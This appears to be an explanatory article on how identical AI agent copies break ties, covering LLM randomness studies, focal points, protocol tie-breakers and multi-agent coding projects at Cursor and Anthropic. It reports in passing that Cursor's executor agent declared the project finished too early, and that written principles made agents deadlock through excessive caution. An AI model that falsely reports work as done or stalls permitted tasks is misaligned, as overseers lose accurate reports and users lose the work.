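Reasoning before answering doesn't supply the missing randomness. Coronado-Blázquez read the reasoning of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 as it tried to pick a random number. It often proposed rolling dice or running a Python program, neither of which it could do. Once, with no access to a clock, it assumed the time was 3:14:23 p.m. and calculated its "random" number from the seconds.

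### Six models and nine probabilities

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). In one task, the prompt offered two letters and told the model to choose a particular one with a stated probability, which took nine values from 1% to 99%. Each decision started a new conversation, and Foster varied the letters and their order.

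When the odds were unequal, the models almost always chose the more likely letter. A perfect randomizer would have chosen the less likely one in about 17% of these decisions. With reasoning on, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 never chose it, Luna chose it in 6 of 960 decisions, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. In 64.5% of Gemma 4's replies, the reasoning appeared to report the result of an imagined draw, but the result was never the less likely letter. If two robots always chose the more likely option and were each told to go with a probability of 3/14, both would wait every time.

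Reasoning made some models less random. Qwen3.8's average error across the nine probabilities doubled, from 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first. But Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that the older Qwen3 was more biased with reasoning turned off. It then answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

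The table shows how often each model chose the named letter when told to do so half the time, and its average error across all nine probabilities, with and without a tool that returns a random number. All the models had reasoning turned on.

| Model | Chose the named letter | When listed first | When listed second | Average error without tool (points) | Average error with tool (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
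| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 67% | 58% | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 77% | 92% | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 35% | 67% | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 70% | 45% | 95% | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | 77% | 75% | 78% | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 90% | 84% | 95% | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Gemini's 51% looks like a fair coin, but it is an average of two unfair ones.

The tool nearly eliminated the errors. It returned a number between 0 and 1, and the models usually chose the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. The remaining errors are about what a perfect randomizer would show by chance: 2.5 points for the commercial models, which made fewer decisions, and 1.3 for the others.

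Showing the models their own past choices helped much less. Over ten decisions with a 50/50 target, five of the six models came close to an even split, but they did it by switching letters 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected by chance. When told to choose a letter one third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, as if it were aiming for a fixed count.

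Alternating between two options is a poor way to break a tie. Suppose two copies have just made the same choice, and each independently switches with probability 0.9. They tie again if both switch or neither does, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If each flipped a fair coin instead, the probability would be 0.5.

### What the bias costs two copies

If two copies each independently chose the named letter 84% of the time, as Luna did, they would choose different letters with probability 0.27, compared with 0.5 if each flipped a fair coin. Breaking a tie would then take 3.7 rounds on average instead of two.

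That calculation uses the average over all versions of the prompt, but copies in the same situation may see the same version and be biased in the same way by its ordering. Luna's copies would differ with probability 0.35 when the named letter is listed first, and only 0.15 when it is listed second.

The averages are far more misleading in Foster's second experiment, a version of the game matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row generally does better when the choices match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column does better when they don't. A player can lose out if the opponent anticipates their choice, so in the version with equal stakes, both players should choose each action half the time.

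When Gemma 4 played Row in this version, it chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Half the prompts listed Top first, so it chose Top 50% of the time overall, but two copies given the same prompt would always have chosen the same action. For the other five models, pairs of replies to the same prompt agreed 94% to 100% of the time.

A designer could exploit this bias by reversing the list for one of two copies. But something outside the copies would have to decide which one gets the reversed list, so this is a form of role assignment.

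### When a model doesn't use the tool

Foster also raised Row's prize for Top and Left to four and then eight times the base prize. In equilibrium, Row should still choose Top half the time, because Column's payoffs haven't changed and any other mix would give Column an advantage. Column should choose Left less often to offset Row's larger prize.

Without the tool, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies at the highest prize, much like the people in a 2001 experiment with the same game. Foster read a sample of the reasoning, including 16 replies from Gemma 4. In all 16, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly but then settled on one action. In one reply, it said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

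Some models used the random number tool less often when the prize grew. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions with equal stakes but in only 7% with the larger prizes. Pairs of Gemma 4 copies playing Row agreed 93% of the time at the middle prize and 98% at the highest. Gemini used the tool in every decision with equal stakes but in only 38% at the highest prize. Haiku used it almost every time, and an opponent who had studied its choices could not reliably profit from them. The same was true of Luna. Against the other four models, such an opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

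In the doorway game with unequal shares, each robot might similarly skip the draw to go for the larger payoff. Foster didn't test an anti-coordination game, so the size of this risk is unknown.

### Getting randomness from the model's own text

A model can get closer to a fair draw by making many small random choices instead of one. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and then calculate the answer from it. The models often added up the characters' numeric codes and took the remainder after dividing by the number of options.

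The calculation can remove a large bias. Suppose each character's code is even 70% of the time, independently of the others. The sum of n codes is then even with probability (1 + 0.4^n)/2, which is 70% for one character but 50.005% for ten. With this method, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to the accuracy of a real random number generator.

The method is less reliable when the characters aren't independent. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeat patterns in these strings, which makes their choices biased and correlated. Misaki and Akiba acknowledge that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the calculation wrong, and that some models use only the first character. The string also has to differ between copies, but at temperature zero, two copies with the same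 prompt would normally write the same one.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) introduced verbalized rejection sampling, which gets part of its randomness from outside the model. Suppose a robot should go with probability 3/14. An ordinary program proposes Go or Wait with equal probability, and the model decides whether to accept. It should always accept Wait and accept Go with probability 3/11. After each rejection, the program makes a new proposal.

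In tests on 101 probabilities, this method cut the average error of Meta's Llama 3.1 from about 20 percentage points to 6. It also more than halved the error of the other three models in most cases. When the researchers always proposed the same option, Llama's error fell only to about 12 points, so much of the improvement came from the external draw. Two copies trying to break a tie gain nothing from the extra step, because they need a 50/50 choice and the program's proposal already provides one.

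### Where to make the draw

Designers have three practical ways to give each copy a reliable private draw.

| Source of the draw | What the model has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A random number tool | Call the tool and follow the result | The model doesn't call it, or the tool reuses a seed |
| A random number in each copy's prompt | Turn the number into a choice | A small model miscalculates, or two copies get the same number |
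| The code around the model | Nothing, or only state the probabilities | The designer didn't foresee the tie |

A tool that runs code is riskier than one that returns a number. Gu and colleagues let Google's Gemini models write and run Python programs to make random choices, but the results were almost deterministic, possibly because the system reset the random seed to the same value for every run. Telling the models to take the seed from the current time reduced this bias in those that followed the instruction. The bias could return when several requests ran at nearly the same time, as with the hundred restaurant assistants.

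The surrounding software can avoid this problem by drawing a fresh random number for each copy and putting it in the prompt. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could use such a number to choose fairly among ten digits, but the two smaller versions could not. The software has to supply the number because models favoured certain seeds when Gu and colleagues told them to invent their own.

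Making the draw in code is the most dependable option when the designer knows where ties will occur. The model can still choose the probabilities and pass them to the code. In Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's error was 0.03 when it described a prescribed distribution, but at least 0.43 with every method that asked it for one choice at a time.

Agents that work more freely will meet ties nobody planned for, so they need a random-number tool and a clear rule for using it. Foster's prompt said only that the tool was available "if you find it useful", yet all six models used it in nearly every decision when the prompt also prescribed the probabilities. An instruction such as "if another agent wants the same file, draw a number and go ahead only if it is below 0.5" is therefore safer than telling agents to vary their timing, as a DPBench prompt does, because varying their timing requires the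 model to randomize without the tool.

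## Conventions and focal points

Copies don't need random draws if they share a rule that settles the encounter. When two robots meet at a door, "the robot leaving the room goes first" is enough. Every copy has the rule because it is part of the policy. But the rule works only if the situation contains the feature it depends on and both robots interpret that feature the same way.

### Rules of the road

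Rule 14 of the international collision regulations for ships (COLREGs) covers two power-driven ships that meet head on, or nearly so, with a risk of collision. Each must turn to its own right (starboard) so that they pass left side to left side. Copies of the same policy can follow this rule easily because it requires both ships to do the same thing.

The two crews may judge the meeting differently. If one ship turns right while the other expects to pass safely and turns left, they turn into each other's path. A crew in doubt must therefore assume that the meeting is head on.

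Under Rule 15 of the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, when two ships are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way, and the other normally holds its course and speed. Both crews follow the same rule, but only one sees the other ship on its right, so they act differently. Two robots running the same policy need a similar rule when they meet at a door.

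### Four cars at a crossing

At an American four-way stop, the first car to arrive goes first. If cars arrive together, each driver yields to the car on the right. When two cars are on adjacent roads, the one on the right goes first. When there are three, the one with an empty road on its right goes first. When there are four, every driver has a car on the right, so each waits for the next in a circle and nobody moves, as in the dining philosophers problem.

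When four copies arrive at a crossing together, no deterministic rule based only on left, right and straight ahead can pick one to go first. Rotating the crossing by a quarter turn puts each car in the next one's place without changing what any car sees, so all four would act the same way. A rule based on compass directions would work if every car knows which way north is, because only one car comes from the north. That car could go first, and the others could follow in clockwise order.

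The designer needs a feature that puts the copies in a line, with a first and a last, and "on the right of" can instead form a circle. Arrival time does form a line, except when two arrivals are too close for the sensors to separate. (Fixed ranks and identifiers avoid such ties.)

### Focal points

People often coordinate without any agreed rule. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York if they had not arranged a place and couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Terminal at noon. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option that stands out to everybody for reasons beyond its payoff.

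The philosopher David Lewis built on this in *Convention* (1969). He describes a convention as a regular way of behaving in a recurring coordination problem. People follow it because they expect others to, and they prefer to follow it as long as others do. A different regularity would have worked as well. For example, a country that drives on the right could have driven on the left instead.

Focal points usually help people choose the same option, which can be harmful in an anti-coordination game. If one restaurant stands out, the hundred assistants may all try to book it. The robots at the door need a feature that makes one robot stand out.

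*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with people on questions from an earlier experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list of options, such as five times of the week. Respondents were told either to simply pick an option or to choose the same one as an unseen partner. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

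| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People agreed much more when they were trying to, whereas the models agreed almost as much without trying as when they tried. This is a disadvantage for copies that need to choose differently from each other. On a question with five options, a score of 2.21 means that two replies match 44% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice.

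Each column of models in the table covers one family. When the researchers pooled seven models from three families, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions. Different things stood out to people and models. When guessing which year a partner would choose from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Longer reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list, which the researchers had shuffled.

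Telling the pooled models that they and their partner were from Nottingham raised their scores to the human level or above. These are mostly older open-weight models, so the exact scores may not hold for current ones.

A board game in the same paper is closer to the doorway problem. Two players at different squares each assign every disk to themselves or the other player, without communicating. If they agree, the player they chose gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Over ten boards, two players who each claimed everything had a combined score of −41.6. Pairs of people scored 51.5, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B scored about 61 when paired with people.

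The model behaved much like a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. Two copies of that rule could disagree only if a disk was equally far from both players. The greedy players each lost a fifth of every disk's value, or 20.8 points, so the disks were worth 104 points in total. Two copies of the nearer-player rule would share all 104 points.

### Turning one success into a precedent

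When nothing in the situation distinguishes the copies, they can use what happened in their earlier encounters. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players who have the same preferences and meet repeatedly, and in some of their examples the players use precedents as focal points. Players can choose at random until they find a pair of actions that succeeds. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, describe how players can then keep coordinating by repeating that pair or by alternating between it and the other successful pair.

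The original analysis concerns matching games, but the idea carries over to the door. Suppose the two robots expect to meet there many times:

1. In the first round, each makes a private random draw, and both wait. Each remembers "I waited, and so did the other." Their memories match, so they are still symmetric and have to draw again.
2. In the second round, robot A goes and robot B waits. A remembers "I went and the other waited", while B remembers the reverse.

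From the third round on, the same deterministic policy can make the two copies, A and B, act differently. If the rule is to repeat, A always goes first, and if it is to alternate, B goes first next time. The two rules are equally good when the shares are equal, but with unequal shares, repeating would give A 2 and B 1 every time, while alternating would give each an average of 1.5.

A precedent also changes how often the robots should go while they are still drawing. Once the order is settled, each robot earns 1.5 per encounter, so a round in which both wait costs it 1.5 and a crash costs it 5.5. If each goes with probability q, the expected total cost per robot before they first differ is:

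[5.5q² + 1.5(1 − q)²] / [2q(1 − q)]

This is lowest, at about 2.9, when q ≈ 0.34. The best probability is higher than the 0.21 for a single encounter because a lucky round is worth more when the robots can reuse it. Robots that forgot each encounter would lose about 1.2 every time they met, so by the third encounter they would have lost more than robots that remember.

Goyal and Janssen object that a precedent doesn't determine how to continue it. Repeating, alternating and infinitely many other patterns all fit what the players have seen. Suppose A has just gone first. If A repeats and B alternates, both go and crash. If A alternates and B repeats, both wait. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need some existing convention before they can learn a new one.

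Their objection is serious for strangers but not for exact copies, because a shared policy makes both copies continue the precedent in the same way. The difficulty for copies is more practical, because each must recognize the other and remember their last meeting. Two robots that share one door can do this, but two cars in a fleet of 4,000 may never meet again.

### Two meanings of "symmetry breaking"

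Symmetry breaking solves the doorway problem, but some researchers who study zero-shot coordination use the term for a fault. In zero-shot coordination, agents trained separately must work together the first time they meet. The symmetry here is between options, such as driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent breaks it by settling on one option, and coordination fails if its partner has settled on the other.

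*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the fault with the lever game. Two players each choose one of ten levers and earn its value only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1, and the tenth is worth 0.9. The usual training method, self-play, pairs a policy with its own copy. The policy learns to choose one of the levers worth 1, but which one depends on chance. When two separately trained policies are paired, which is called cross-play, they choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11.

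Other-play trains an agent for this situation. It looks for the policy π with the highest value of:

average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

Here J is the pair's expected reward, and φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. A policy that always chooses lever 3 therefore trains with a partner that may choose any of the nine equal levers, and earns 0.11 on average. No relabelling moves the lever worth 0.9, because no other lever has that value. A policy that chooses it earns 0.9 every time, so other-play selects it. In Hu and colleagues' tests, separately trained agents coordinated on that lever when trained with other-play but failed to coordinate when trained with self-play.

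Exact copies don't face this fault, as long as they see the levers labelled in the same way.

| | Exact copies | Separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lever game | Always match, and can earn 1 | Match one time in nine after self-play |
| Doorway game, deterministic policies | Both go or both wait | Succeed only if one learned to go and the other to wait |

Other-play would therefore cost a fleet of exact copies 0.1 per round in the lever game for no benefit.

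### Cat and Dog

Language models are a more complicated case because two instances of one model may have different roles and therefore different prompts. Hayler and colleagues tested them on Cat and Dog, a game for two players separated by a wall. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to work out which. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which earns them 1 point. Bob then earns the pair 10 points for a correct guess and loses them 10 for a wrong one, or he can quit and earn them half a point.

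If both players know that "on" means cat, they score 10. But "on" could equally well mean dog, and without an agreed code a guess scores 0 on average. Strangers should therefore remove the wall and take the safe 5.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, and in one game it did so even though it had reasoned that the choice was arbitrary. Its partner, GPT-5.2, treated "on" as naturally meaning dog.

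GPT-5.2 did better than most models as Alice, removing the wall about 75% of the time. When the researchers added to the prompt that its partner was an identical instance of the same model, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. It turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. The addition to the prompt should have helped, since a model with a consistent idea of the natural code could safely use that code with its copy and score 10.

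Alice and Bob are copies, but they face different questions, so a model's answer as Alice may not fit its answer as Bob. Knowing they were copies made the instances more confident in a shared code that they didn't have.

Newer models varied widely in the original game, without the added sentence. At their highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%. At its lowest setting, Claude Opus 5 never removed it.

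### The narrow tunnel

The appendix to the same paper describes a task much like the doorway game. Two agents stand at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and have to swap places, but the middle tile has room for only one. Each turn, both choose left, right or stay, and if both try to enter the middle tile, neither moves. The pair loses a point per turn.

When the researchers prompted a model for every move, it nearly always got past its own copy. Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in all 50 games and GPT-5.2 in 49. GPT-5.2 was slower, with an average score of −8.9 compared with Grok's −5.6. The copies' situations weren't perfectly symmetric, because one was heading left and the other right, and a model can base a convention on that difference.

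In another version, models wrote a program in advance to control both players. The players failed 7% of the time when both ran the same program, and 20% of the time when each ran a different program by the same model. The two most common rules were "left goes first" and "right goes first", and the models tended to describe their own choice as natural. If agents with different rules meet, either both push into the middle tile or both wait outside it.

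Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 never failed when paired with copies of themselves, but failed 67% of the time when paired with other programs it had written. The 67% figure comes from only three pairs of programs. Still, robots may clash in this way if each robot's model writes its own control program. A company will avoid this if it has a model write one program and installs it on every robot.

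In a different game, a program written by Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it met its own copy. Two players have ten rounds to pull the same lever out of five equal ones, but each sees the levers numbered in a private random order. After a miss, one player should switch to the lever the other pulled, while the other stays. The program starts with lever 1. After a miss, it switches if the other player's lever has a higher number than its own, and otherwise stays.

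Each copy starts at the lever it numbers 1. After a miss, the other player's lever has a higher number in each copy's own numbering, so each moves to it and they swap levers. The other player is then at the copy's own lever 1, a lower number, so both stay where they are for the rest of the game. They score only if their first pulls match, which happens in one game in five. This fits the measured result that Claude's programs scored nothing in 79% of games against themselves. The same program did well with one by DeepSeek, which moved to the other player's lever after every miss. In the third round, Claude's program stays and DeepSeek's joins it.

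### Written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short set of written principles and put them in every agent's prompt. In the first version, they told agents to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention. Agents had to ask whether a different code would work just as well and whether the players' roles could be flipped.

The table shows three of the games, each played by two copies of the same model. The ten-round game is a variant of Cat and Dog in which players can build up a code over the rounds. In the bridge game, both players have to cross a bridge that collapses if they are on it together for more than one turn in a row. A collapse subtracts 1,000 points from the score, and each turn subtracts 1. A game counts as a failure if its score is at or below a set threshold, which is −20 for the bridge game.

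| Game | Model | Score without principles | Score with principles | Failures without | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| Ten rounds | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| Ten rounds | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |
| Bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14% | 30% |
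| Bridge | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | −13.72 | 10% | 10% |

In Cat and Dog, the principles worked perfectly. They also worked between different models, where all 16 pairings of four models averaged exactly 5. Examples of good coordination from other games helped much less.

In the ten-round game, the same advice cut scores by 40% to 48%. Players without the advice used early rounds to establish a code and then earned close to 10 points a round, while those who received it took the safe 5 every round and never set that precedent.

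The bridge game shows how the principles can affect copies that need different roles. Grok's average score improved greatly because the bridge stopped collapsing (a single collapse in 50 games would have pulled the average below −20). But its failure rate doubled because the players deadlocked, each waiting for the other to step onto the bridge.

An automated search found a shorter principle, that agents should prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. Grok performed better overall with this principle than with the handwritten version. The researchers still consider excessive caution an open problem, though they prefer it to agents confidently relying on a code that the partner doesn't share.

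The advice to avoid roles that could be swapped rules out every good outcome when copies meet at a door. Copies that run the same policy can safely use an arbitrary rule about who goes first, as long as the rule gives them different roles.

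## Role assignment, priorities and locks

If the two robots at the door have serial numbers, the one with the lower number can go first. Labels can also belong to the things copies compete for, such as forks, or to the tasks they must divide.

### Numbering the forks

Dijkstra's solution to the dining philosophers problem numbers the forks 1 to 5 and leaves the philosophers identical. Every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of the two adjacent forks first.

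Philosopher 1 sits between forks 1 and 2, philosopher 2 between forks 2 and 3, and so on around to philosopher 5, who sits between forks 5 and 1. If they all get hungry at once, the first four each reach for the fork on the same side, but philosopher 5 reaches for fork 1, on the other side. Philosophers 1 and 5 want the same fork, and whoever misses it waits without one. That leaves fork 5 free, so someone who already has one fork can take it and eat.

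The same reasoning rules out every deadlock of this kind. In such a deadlock, some philosophers would wait in a circle, each holding one fork and waiting for the fork held by the next. Under Dijkstra's rule, philosophers holding a fork only wait for one with a higher number. The fork numbers would therefore have to rise at every step around the circle, which is impossible because the circle returns to the first fork.

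This argument works for any number of agents and resources. Two coding agents that both need the parser file and the test file can't deadlock over them if both lock the files in alphabetical order. But an agent that has locked the test file and then discovers that it needs the parser must release its lock and start again. (DPBench tests whether language models do better when a prompt gives them such an order.)

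Ordering can also waste time. In the worst case, philosophers 1, 2 and 3 each hold one fork while philosopher 4 eats. The five then eat one after another, although there are enough forks for two to eat at once.

### Comparing identifiers

Several widely used protocols settle ties by comparing numbers that belong to the two sides.

| Protocol | What the two sides compare | Who yields | If the values are equal |
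|---|---|---|---|
| ICE (internet calls) | Tiebreaker numbers | The device with the smaller number | The device that receives the other's message counts as having the larger number |
| BGP (internet routing) | Router identifiers | The router with the lower identifier | The router in the network with the smaller network number yields |
| TCAS (aircraft) | 24-bit aircraft addresses | The aircraft with the higher address | Addresses should be unique, and duplicates can cause missed alerts |

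ICE helps two devices find a path across the internet for a call. They test several paths, and the device in the "controlling" role picks one. Normally, the device that started the process takes this role, but when a third party sets up the call, both devices may take the same role. *RFC 8445* (Keranen, 2018) explains how to fix this.

Suppose both devices have taken control, and A's tiebreaker is 900 while B's is 400. A ends up in control whichever message arrives first. If B's message reaches A first, A keeps control and replies with an error, which makes B switch roles. If A's message reaches B first, B switches immediately.

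If the numbers are equal and the two messages cross, each device sends the other an error and both give up control. This creates a new conflict, because neither device now controls the call. But a device that switches roles after an error must also change its number, so the next comparison can break the tie. The numbers are random and 64 bits long, so they should almost never match unless the devices share a seed, in which case their new numbers may match too.

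BGP is the protocol that networks use to tell each other which internet addresses they can reach. Two BGP routers sometimes open connections to each other at the same moment and end up with two when they need one. If each closed the connection it had opened, they would have none. *RFC 4271* (Rekhter, 2006) requires both to keep the connection opened by the router with the higher identifier.

This identifier was originally one of the router's addresses under IPv4, the older internet addressing system, but networks that use only the newer IPv6 have no such addresses. *Autonomous-System-Wide Unique BGP Identifier for BGP-4* (Chen and Yuan, 2011) therefore requires identifiers to be unique only within a network. A duplicate identifier within one network is an error, but if routers in different networks have the same identifier, they compare their networks' numbers instead.

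### Which aircraft climbs

TCAS, a last resort against mid-air collisions, tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft gets dangerously close. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), at least 25,000 aircraft carry the current generation, and all four manufacturers use the same collision avoidance and coordination logic. Two airliners on a collision course are therefore likely to be running copies of one policy, which has to send them in opposite vertical directions.

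The two systems coordinate by radio:

1. Before choosing a direction, each system checks whether the other aircraft has already announced one. If it has, the system normally chooses the opposite.
2. If no announcement has arrived, the system works out from the aircraft's paths which direction is better, and announces its choice.
3. If both systems choose at the same time and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher address reverses.

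Usually one system detects the danger slightly before the other, so the first step is enough. The address matters only when both choose before receiving an announcement, like two robots that both find the doorway clear. The order of the steps is sensible because the aircraft's paths, unlike their addresses, carry information about which manoeuvre is safer. Most encounters need no coordination. EUROCONTROL reports that in 80% of cases only one aircraft receives an instruction, and in 16% both do.

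A fixed rank can give authority to the wrong aircraft. The aircraft with the lower address controls the choice of direction, including some later reversals, even though the address has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to recognize that the first instruction has failed. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) found that, because of this rule, a proposal to improve reversals could help in only half of one class of problem encounters.

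### Ranking warehouse robots

In priority planning, a traffic system ranks the robots and plans their routes one at a time. The highest-ranked robot gets its shortest route. Each later robot gets the best route that avoids the robots already planned, which the system treats as moving obstacles.

Planning one robot at a time greatly reduces the computation. If each of ten robots can move in four directions or wait, they have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible joint moves at every step. A priority planner checks only five moves at each step for the robot it is planning.

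However, a bad priority order can leave a robot with no route. Suppose robots A and B must swap places in a single-lane aisle of five tiles, with a side bay next to tile 4. A starts on tile 1, B starts on tile 5, and each can move one tile per step.

- If A ranks first, B moves to tile 4, pulls into the bay and lets A pass.
- If B ranks first, it drives straight down the aisle and reaches tile 3 as soon as A could. A can't get to the bay in time, so the planner finds no route for it.

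Trying the other order solves this case, but if the bay is next to tile 3, both orders fail because the lower-ranked robot can't reach tile 3 before the other one does. The swap would be easy if the higher-ranked robot waited briefly, but a priority planner never makes a robot wait for one below it.

Fixed ranks also favour the same robots every time. In the doorway game with unequal shares, the highest-ranked robot gets 2 in every encounter and the lowest-ranked gets 1. At a busy door, the lowest-ranked robot may wait indefinitely while others keep going ahead, which is called starvation in computing. Some planners prevent this by raising a robot's priority the longer it has been travelling and resetting it on arrival. Two robots that set off together have equal priority, so they still need a fixed number to break the tie.

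### Lock files for sixteen coding agents

Sixteen Claude agents built a C compiler, dividing the work among themselves without a leader. According to Carlini's February 2026 account, the project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux kernel for three processor families.

An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. This file was a lock, which reserved the task for that agent. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the version-control system that combined their work, forced the second to choose another. Carlini reports that agents usually picked the "next most obvious" problem, and copies are likely to find the same problem obvious. The lock used small differences in timing, since the second agent learned of the first one's claim before doing the work.

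Locks could not divide the work on the kernel, because every agent ran into the same bug. Carlini got the agents working on different bugs by using GCC, an established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program could narrow the search by giving some of those files to GCC. Agents could then find and fix different bugs in different files. Afterwards, they still had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

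The agents' quick tests also differed. Each agent could run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Its sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the files.

Carlini also gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler faster, one improved the compiler's output, one criticized the design and one wrote documentation. He did not report a run without these roles, so the project doesn't show how much they contributed.

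### Planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor's engineers also began with equal agents and a lock, but got much worse results. In the project that Lin described in January 2026, the agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which they were supposed to lock before changing. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some agents held the lock too long, did not release it, or failed while holding it, and some changed the file without locking it.

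Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting didn't solve the problem, and that agents rarely used a tool for waiting until another agent had finished. Carlini's agents may have avoided these delays because each task had its own lock, so an agent that held one for hours blocked only that task. The projects also used different models, so the locks may not be the whole explanation.

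Cursor went through several designs before finding one that worked.

| Design | How agents got their work | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents with a lock | Claimed it in a shared file | Long waits and misuse of the lock |
| Equal agents without a lock | Claimed it in the file, but a change failed if the file had changed since the agent read it | Confusion, and avoidance of hard tasks |
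| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner wrote a full plan, and the executor assigned tasks | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan couldn't adapt |
| One executor with workers | The executor planned and assigned tasks continuously | It stopped at random, did work itself and declared the project finished too early |
| Planners, sub-planners and workers | Each planner created tasks for its own part of the project | Agents sometimes changed the same code |

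In the final design, each worker has one task and its own copy of the code. It doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, the system sends its report to the planner that requested the task. A planner can hand part of its area to a sub-planner, which can do the same. The system ran for a week without intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

Cursor chose to tolerate the remaining clashes. An "integrator" agent that checked and combined everyone's work had become a bottleneck, because hundreds of workers had to go through it. When Cursor required perfect code before every commit, one small error could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way, much like Carlini's agents on the kernel. Lin found it more efficient to accept a small, steady rate of errors and suggests a final clean-up before release.

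Roles seem to have helped, but Lin describes a series of engineering changes rather than a controlled experiment. Cursor also changed models and prompts during the project, so we can't tell from its experience how much of the improvement came from the hierarchy.

### When roles made little difference

Anthropic compared different structures more directly in August 2026 by having swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game. Each swarm had 12 hours, a shared forum and a shared code repository. One prompt told the agents only to form teams and work together. Another prescribed the types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the "CEO" and told the others to take assignments from it.

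The prompts made little difference. All three led to bad games, with baffling interfaces and speeds that didn't suit human players. This is limited evidence against assigning roles, because Anthropic thinks the models lacked taste in game design, and dividing the work differently wouldn't fix that. Anthropic's charts of how the agents worked together also average the results across the three prompts, so they don't show whether having a CEO reduced clashes.

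Differences between models were much clearer. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to the codebase. In swarms of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but completed few. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

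The agents in effect assigned themselves roles by keeping to separate files. This prevents clashes, as giving each robot its own room would, but the parts of a large program have to work together.

Cursor's hierarchy may have worked better because software enforced it, though neither company tested this explanation. Cursor's worker agents had separate copies of the code and no way to message each other, whereas Anthropic's CEO agent had only a prompt telling the other agents to follow its assignments.

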